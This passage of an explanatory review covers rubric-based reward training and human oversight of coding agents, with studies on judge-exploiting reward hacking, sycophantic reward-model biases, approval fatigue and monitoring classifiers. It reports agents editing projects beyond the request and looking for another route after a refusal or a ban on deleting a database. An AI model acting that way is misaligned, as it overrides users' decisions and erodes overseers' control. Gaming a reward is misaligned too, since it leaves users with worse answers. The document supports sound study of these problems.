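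MMLU scores didn't change even as the model became much less accurate on open-ended questions, so stable MMLU scores in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence that their edits had no side effects. Gaebler and colleagues checked political lean against helpfulness and harm, but not whether the edits affected the length of answers or the confidence they expressed.

Developers often test an edited reward by having it score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't establish whether the edit worked. They construct four cases that all have the same old reward, edited reward, true reward and measured features on the test answers. The cases differ only in the model that training starts from. The edit succeeds in the first case, succeeds but also changes an unrelated feature in the second, moves the problem elsewhere in the third, and removes something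 useful in the fourth. These differences appear only in the answers that the trained policies produce.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to rule out these side effects. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved but didn't track other unwanted features that might also have changed.

### What the steering experiments leave open

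Gaebler and colleagues edited the weights of eight items: two for political argument, four for helpfulness, one for sycophancy and one for performative independence. The full rubric has 329 items, 240 of which weren't in the reward. Success with these eight is encouraging, but some of the other items concern behaviour that is rarer or harder to judge.

The experiments also used single answers of at most 512 tokens, and the policies ran no commands and changed no files. An agent that cleans up branches makes a series of decisions, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. It is still unknown whether a higher weight on staying within the request would change those decisions.

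The training method probably made the edits look more reliable than they would be in reinforcement learning. The researchers had varied the candidates along the behaviour they wanted to change, so the pool usually contained a suitable answer. The reward could also do only limited damage, because it could select only from that pool. In on-policy training, the policy repeatedly generates new answers as it changes, and may find ones that score well for the wrong reasons. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study this problem directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

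The researchers trained only one policy for each setting. The trends were consistent across three models, so the main results are unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between neighbouring settings could still be noise.

### A checklist for a reward edit

Developers can use these checks for any change to a weight, such as the increase from 2 to 4 in the branch-cleaning rubric.

1. Check that the criterion measures the intended behaviour. Compare traces that differ only in whether the agent stayed within the request, then traces that differ only in politeness or length. The score should change in the first comparison and not in the second.
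2. Count how many rankings the edit changes, and read some of the affected examples. If the new reward selects the same traces as the old one, training on those selections can't produce a different policy.
3. Compare the spread of the old and new rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but makes reinforcement learning favour high-scoring behaviour more strongly, so a change in scale can look like an effect of the edited criterion.
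4. Train a control policy on the unedited reward with the same prompts and settings. Comparing the new policy only with the original model mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of further training.
5. Try several weights, including an extreme one, and repeat the training with different random seeds. The intended behaviour should change steadily with the weight, by more than it varies between seeds.
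6. Test new outputs on kinds of task that training didn't include. After training on code branches, for example, see whether the agent also asks before deleting shared documents.
7. Decide before training which side effects to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For the branch-cleaning agent, developers should add the share of clear requests that it completes without asking an unnecessary question.
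8. Have people or a different judge assess a sample of the outputs. A policy that has learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes will still look good to that judge.
9. Repeat the test with the training method planned for release and at least two different starting models. If that would cost too much, use best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run first, and treat the result as provisional.

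## What happens when a readable reward is optimised hard

The steering experiments by Gaebler and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning, where a policy has more freedom to exploit its reward. Developers can read every criterion in a reward, agree with all of them, and still end up with a worse policy. A criterion may be missing, the judge may score a criterion wrongly, or one criterion may have too much weight.

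### The argument from a missing attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can put only some of them into an agent's reward. Their argument rests on four main assumptions:

- The person is better off whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Once those run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls.
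- The reward rises with each attribute it counts, ignores the rest and never changes.
- The agent keeps going until its reward is as high as it can get.

If the agent settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts. This would increase the reward, so the agent could not have settled yet.

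Suppose people value three attributes that share a budget of 9:

intended value = √a + √b + √c, where a + b + c = 9

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The reward includes only √a + √b, so the agent gradually moves resources from c to a and b.

| a, b, c | Reward | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
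| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The reward and intended value both rise at first, but by the end the reward has more than doubled and intended value is lower than when it started. There is plenty of c at the start, so an extra unit of a or b is worth more, and a developer would have had good reason to approve the reward then. The same reward becomes harmful after (3, 3, 3). The last step in the table adds 0.24 to the reward and subtracts 0.76 from intended value.

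The starting point matters too. The intended value at (0.1, 0.1, 8.8) is only 3.60, so moving from there to the same final state would increase it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two further conditions, optimisation can leave the person worse off by any amount. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. In the example, c cannot go below zero, so the loss is limited.

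Language models fit these assumptions only partly. A policy can often improve in several ways at once, and developers normally stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum. But some qualities compete. For example, an answer that covers more points is usually longer.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubric rewards under reinforcement learning. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five passes through about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

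The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others, with all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the trained policies' answers using the same rubrics, and the panel's grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92.1% in both subjects.

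Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met was rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores stayed close together, and the rejected share was between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

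The problem also occurred with larger policies. When the researchers repeated the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The judge was right about 83% of the time, but by the end of training, 65% of the new credit it gave in medicine was wrong. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all criteria and the second covers only newly credited ones. Even so, training favours answers that benefit from the judge's mistakes, so developers can't rely on an accuracy test from before training.

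With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at 0.293 at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its improvement, although the training reward was still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score rose until the final checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help classify 53,447 of the judges' mistakes. In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but lacked the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

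Splitting multi-part criteria into separate items might prevent some of these mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls vacuous credit, in which a judge scores a criterion highly even though the required information or action is missing.

### Correct scores for worse answers

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

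This may be because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

During training, the share of content-requiring criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth or avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the extra content raised the reward by roughly 13 percentage points, whereas failing every truth or avoidance criterion would have lowered it by only about 4. The answers also became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

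This resembles the example in which the agent gives up c to gain more a and b. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train another policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as people usually agree with each other. That doesn't show people would share its overall preference for the original model's answers.

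The results also make HealthBench a less convincing measure of quality. It too consists of rubrics, and 76.1% of their weight rewards content that an answer should include. A policy's HealthBench score can therefore improve while its answers get worse in ways the rubrics don't measure. This concern also applies to the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported for rubric training.

### Biases that survive correction

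Some scoring mistakes persist even in highly rated reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested five learned reward models, four of them among the strongest available. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five scored wrong answers higher without the expression of doubt. A policy trained on such scores could learn to sound certain when it should not.

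The reward models also agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions where they would otherwise have scored the correct answer highest. These tests covered only learned reward models, but an LLM judge that scores a rubric may have similar biases.

Attempts to correct a bias can create the opposite one. An older reward model in the study favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, favoured short ones, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

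To reduce such biases, the researchers compared a reward model's activations on different versions of the same answers, such as hedged and direct ones. They took the difference between the average activations as a direction and removed it before scoring. When they chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, removing the length direction lowered the average correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

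How much to remove depends on the reward model. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. The method did not solve sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were wrong.

A correction can also achieve its aim and still leave the policy worse, as with the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested. The penalty is a simple, readable addition to a black-box reward:

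new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used GRPO for 600 steps with a Skywork reward model, with four runs for each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). The length penalty made the policy less accurate and more confident. It also made the policy's confidence a poorer guide to correctness, with AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. The policy may have shortened its answers partly by leaving out expressions of doubt. Someone reading the formula could reasonably approve of a penalty for long answers without foreseeing this effect.

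### Telling the three failures apart

All three failures can produce a rising training reward. Developers can tell them apart by marking the same answers with a better judge using the same rubric, then comparing the answers without the rubric. They also need to track the score for each criterion.

| Failure | Training judge's score | Better judge's score with the same rubric | Preference without the rubric | Scores for individual criteria |
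|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge scores a criterion wrongly | Rises | Levels off or falls | Often turns against the trained policy | The judges disagree about particular criteria |
| A criterion is missing | Rises | Rises | Turns against the trained policy | Listed criteria can all improve |
| The weights trade criteria badly | Rises | Rises | Turns against the trained policy | Some improve while an important one gets worse |

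Several of these failures can occur together, so the patterns are only a guide. The medical rubrics gave little weight to checks for truth or avoidance, and they probably left out other faults. The helpfulness edit by Gaebler and colleagues is a clearer example of a weighting problem, because the rubric measured harm throughout but the higher weights on helpfulness overrode it.

Reading samples helps confirm the diagnosis. In the branch-cleaning example, suppose an agent claims to have checked whether the user had authorised every deletion. If the trace shows no such check but the judge still gives credit for staying within the request, the judge is at fault. If the agent deletes only local branches but destroys a colleague's unfinished work, and no criterion covers that, the rubric is incomplete. If the judge correctly marks an agent down for deleting shared branches but the agent still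 gets the highest reward, the weights are wrong.

In ordinary training, it can be hard to tell which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add known biases to a judge so that they can see when the reward and the quality of the answers begin to diverge. They also use this setup to test an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs.

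### Better judges and earlier stopping

Developers can decide when to stop training by using a held-out judge, which takes no part in it. Every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score answers to prompts unlike those used in training. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at step 200 would have avoided the later decline on HealthBench.

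Using a stronger judge during training helps too. With GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, the decline in overall quality, measured without rubrics, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, though the original models still scored higher.

Running three strong judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric:

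gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it could serve as a signal to stop. But the panel's score and the gap both depend on the rubric, so neither can reveal a missing criterion.

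### Revising the rubric during training

In the example with a, b and c, a developer who checks progress at (3, 3, 3) can stop the agent or change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly changing the reward can keep improving the outcome if the reward always counts the attributes that matter most at the time. Their proof assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources and that people can respond before it changes too much. It also assumes that people know what they value at each stage, which is difficult when a new fault has yet to appear in the samples.

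Some experiments support revising rubrics. *MetaRubric* revises the rubric and explicitly checks that the required information or action is present. It reports consistent improvements over GRPO with fixed rubrics on medical tasks, including some with images. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before reinforcement learning begins.

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the full list of criteria but uses only a random selection of them for scoring at each step. This may make it harder for a policy to rely on exploiting one criterion, but it can't add a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria that penalise specific faults, but have not tested this. The length-penalty experiment is a reason to train and test again after adding a criterion.

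### Limiting how far the policy moves

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how strongly training can optimise a policy for the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stricter limit, under which the agent may not change any attribute missing from the reward. In the example, c would stay at 7, leaving no resources to raise a or b further, so the limit would prevent improvement as well as harm.

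The usual penalty measures changes in the probability of responses, which may have little to do with how much harm they cause. Suppose an agent deletes shared branches in 5% of runs before training and 95% afterwards. This change requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 2.65, whereas choosing the best of 405 answers, a common kind of test for reward models, allows about 5. A limit strict enough to prevent the deletions could therefore also rule out many useful changes.

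Lamparth and colleagues used a drift penalty throughout their experiment, and accuracy still fell. They didn't compare penalty strengths, so their results don't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped. It would probably slow both the intended improvement and the side effects.

### Combining preferences with separate attributes

A reward model can also learn from overall preferences and attribute ratings together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, built one that outputs both a single preference score and ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They trained the two outputs together, and both use the same internal representation of the response.

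The researchers tested the jointly trained reward model with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy, using both best-of-N sampling and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model estimated the true quality of the answers. With both methods, the jointly trained reward model led to higher estimated quality than the alternatives.

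Training the two parts separately and averaging their scores was less reliable. Estimated quality rose steadily with PPO, but with best-of-N the averaged score did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. Another method, which separated only quality from length, improved results slightly with best-of-N but made them worse with PPO, so accounting for one known bias was evidently not enough.

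In the jointly trained model, the preference score alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs. The attribute ratings therefore seem to help mainly by improving the shared representation. A policy trained only on the preference score can benefit from these ratings, but the score is no easier to read than before. Developers who want a readable reward would need to use the attribute scores directly.

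Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average across the attributes. Because the guarantee covers only the average, accuracy could still fall if the other ratings rose enough to make up for it.

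## Deciding which actions a person approves

People have to catch the mistakes that a good reward can't prevent, but nobody has time to check everything an agent does. So developers have to choose which actions people see, and when.

### Five points of supervision

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Permission prompts add another point of oversight, where a person decides whether to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

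| Point of supervision | What a person could do about the old branches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Deny the agent any deletion on the shared server | People can't foresee every case, and a broad limit also blocks useful work |
| Agreement on a plan | Agree on a list of branches before any deletion | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Approval of single actions | Refuse the delete command | Attention fades when there are many prompts |
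| Live monitoring | Stop the agent when it starts listing remote branches | Someone has to keep watching |
| Review afterwards | Check which branches are gone | It comes too late if nobody can restore them |

All 17 developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues saw a need to constrain agents, but some maintained detailed instructions and lists of forbidden actions while others kept the default settings. They put more effort into planning than into setting these limits. They drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect this was because small tasks finished quickly, which would not be true of agents that run for hours.

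The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and they had found ways to shorten it. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of its actions, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. These shortcuts save a lot of time on ordinary code, but developers who rely on them would probably miss a deleted branch, since tests check the code and not the agent's other actions. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced users may check even less.

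Checking only at the end also wastes work. If each step of a 30-step task has a 3% chance of going wrong, the whole task goes right only 40% of the time, and an early error can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they should save the most time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The result applies to mistakes that people can correct by redoing the work, not to irreversible ones such as destroying a colleague's files.

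### How practitioners answer permission prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share may be higher, since people may not notice or report their own inattention.

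Among respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. Respondents most often said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, perhaps because they can often restore a deleted file. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to do so.

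Most of the practitioners (67.3%) were also less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. Access rights alone can't determine whether an action fits. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it used that access to change others too.

When asked how they oversee agents, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop them during the work, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring. Someone can interrupt an agent now and then without watching it closely, so the first figure doesn't necessarily contradict the reports from developers who rarely watched their agents. Both studies also rely on what people said they did.

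### What a 97% approval rate can show

In practice, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic reported 93% in March. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Among active command-line users, 49.5% have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

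Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, a habit usually called approval fatigue. That may be right, but the rate alone can't establish it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve 97%. A reviewer who refused 30 prompts at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the bad ones on average. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers need to know which prompts should have been refused.

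Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to disagree with it. Rejections of plans and prompts are only loosely comparable, because a user may reject a harmless plan to get a different design. People may also find plans easier to judge, because a plan describes what the agent is going to do, while a prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

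Review times are a better sign than approval rates of whether people are carefully checking an agent's requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's operations become more complex. The most direct test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether anyone refuses it.

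### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Each worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user.

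The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the classifier or a tester were enough to stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Human review added six commands to the 937 that the classifier caught. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so those 116 commands were probably harder for people as well.

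The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier and published them while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were paid to work on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have approved commands more readily than an owner would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored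 100% in this experiment, and Anthropic reports no false-positive rate from it.

Anthropic reported that among real user sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks could explain some of the gap.

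The experiment shows that people are poor at catching a rare dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. It provides little evidence of how well an engineer would review a single change to a production system with ten minutes set aside to examine it. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes of that kind.

### When people know what they are approving

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave people far fewer and much clearer prompts. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or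 amount.

One group reviewed every action. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The last group set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Own rules |
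|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw a clear prompt for every action approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a person may want to extend the original request. Of the people who saw these prompts, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is helpful, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. This makes Yan's catch rates hard to compare with those for Anthropic's dangerous commands, which nobody should have approved.

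The standing rules did worst because participants mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering with the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan can't explain why this group approved more often than the others. Its blocking rate was lower, but the difference was statistically reliable only against the group that approved every action. Yan also assigned later recruits to the standing-rules group without randomisation, although the result was similar when they were excluded.

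### How much attention there is to spend

The obvious response to these failures is to ask about more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models why that can backfire. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C and becomes less reliable with each further review:

reliability at review number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, reliability is 1 at the 25th review, 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 from the 65th onwards. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches between five and six of the dangerous ones. If a filter sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 94% of those nine, or between eight and nine. Using the filter is therefore safer, even though one dangerous action goes through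 without review.

Turan ran a simulation with 125 difficult coding actions. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy referred 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring everything let 57% through. At a capacity of 50, the best share to refer rose to 72%. These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. If the reviewer never tired, it would be best to refer everything. In Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement, so fatigue may matter little in such a short session. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment at least has the shape that Turan assumes.

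Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. If the system refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 routine actions gives the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it refers 26%, the reviewer catches the malicious action until the attacker adds about 100.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study that provides some evidence for selective review without simulating fatigue. In that study, sending selected cases to people raised detection by about 15% over sending everything, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

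Reviewers also need to answer in time. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, treats them as a queue. In the simplest version, with one reviewer and requests that arrive at random,

average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can answer. A reviewer who can answer 30 an hour and receives 24 keeps each request waiting 8 minutes on average. At 27 requests, the wait is 18 minutes, and at 30 it grows without limit. *SARC* counts human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action cheaply. The organisation must then add reviewers, refer fewer actions or block that type of action, and if nobody can answer in time, the system has to treat the request as refused.

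### A rule for choosing what to ask about

A prompt is worth showing if it prevents more harm than it costs:

benefit of asking = p × r × L − c

Here p is the chance that the user would object to the action, L is the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, r is the chance that the reviewer stops it, and c is the loss from the interruption. A clear request makes p small. L is large if people can't undo the action or it affects anything outside the agent's workspace. r depends on the reviewer's capacity and falls as prompts accumulate.

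Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user doesn't want the shared branches deleted, and replacing them would take 200 minutes. A reviewer who catches 60% of such mistakes saves an expected 36 minutes of work, which easily justifies a one-minute interruption. If the same reviewer is tired and catches only 5%, the expected saving falls to 3 minutes. If the agent instead wants to run some tests that have a 0.1% chance of wasting 5 minutes, even a perfect reviewer would save an expected 0.3 seconds.

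Asking does not remove the risk. With the alert reviewer, the expected loss from the branches is still 0.3 × 0.4 × 200, or 24 minutes. If the remaining loss is greater than the action is worth, the agent shouldn't take it at all. Developers will rarely know these numbers, but rough estimates are enough to rank actions and suggest a rule:

1. Block actions that the user or organisation has forbidden, and close off the places and tools that the task doesn't need.
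2. Allow an action without asking if it fits the request, affects only the agent's workspace and is cheap to undo. Keep a record of it.
3. Ask if the action is hard to undo or affects other people, and the request doesn't clearly cover it.
4. If the request does cover the action but a mistake would be very expensive, ask once about the whole operation and give a knowledgeable person time to review it.
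5. Count the prompts this produces. If there are too many, make more actions reversible or narrow the agent's permissions. Don't approve the excess automatically.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate, which blocks an action, allows it or refers it to a person, depending on the action's reversibility and impact. Salerno and colleagues' findings are a reason to consider authorisation as well, because the user may not have wanted even a small, reversible change.

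### Ten sample actions

| Action | Can people undo it? | Who is affected? | Did the user ask for it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests in an isolated environment | Nothing to undo | Nobody else | Implied by the task | Allow |
| Edit a file under version control in the project | Yes | The user | Yes | Allow |
| Delete a local branch already merged into the main code | Yes | The user | Yes, in "clean up old branches" | Allow |
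| Edit another project in the same workspace | Usually | The user, perhaps colleagues | No | Block by limiting access to one project |
| Install an unfamiliar package on the user's machine | Not reliably, since it can run code | The user | Perhaps | Ask, or install it in isolation |
| Delete eight branches on the shared server | Perhaps, if copies exist | Colleagues | Unclear | Ask |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass while arranging a trip | Perhaps | The user | No | Ask |
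| Email a customer after the user requested a draft | No | The customer | Only the draft | Ask |
| Delete rows from a production database | Only from a backup | Customers | Yes | Ask once, with a careful review |
| Put an internal report on a public website | No | The whole organisation | No | Block |

Developers can reduce the number of prompts without giving up control. The agent needs only one prompt for the eight branches if the prompt lists each branch with its owner and the date of its last change. If the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, a mistake does much less harm, and the agent might not need to ask at all. A user who never wants unplanned purchases can set the spending limit to zero.

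Reasonable people will disagree about some rows. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, and their labels agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ of 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but an organisation should expect to set its own thresholds.

### What an answer covers

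A refusal can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether this respected his refusals. Sometimes the user wants the agent to find an alternative, but someone who refuses to let it read a password file probably also objects to its getting the password elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

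Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon Security, describes the same behaviour in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. An agent barred from deleting a database looks for another way to reach the same result. He says Amazon gets much better results when it tells the agent why the action is off limits, such as that it would disrupt a live service. Amazon does not rely on the explanation alone. It also sets an upper limit on each agent's permissions and narrows them to the task.

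Some systems let the user edit an action as well as approve or reject it, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes. For example, if an agent proposes a command to delete old branches, the user could take the shared branches out of the command and approve the rest.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because someone who has clicked "allow" 20 times may have been tired or in a hurry. Yan suggests that the system propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and apply it only after the user confirms it.

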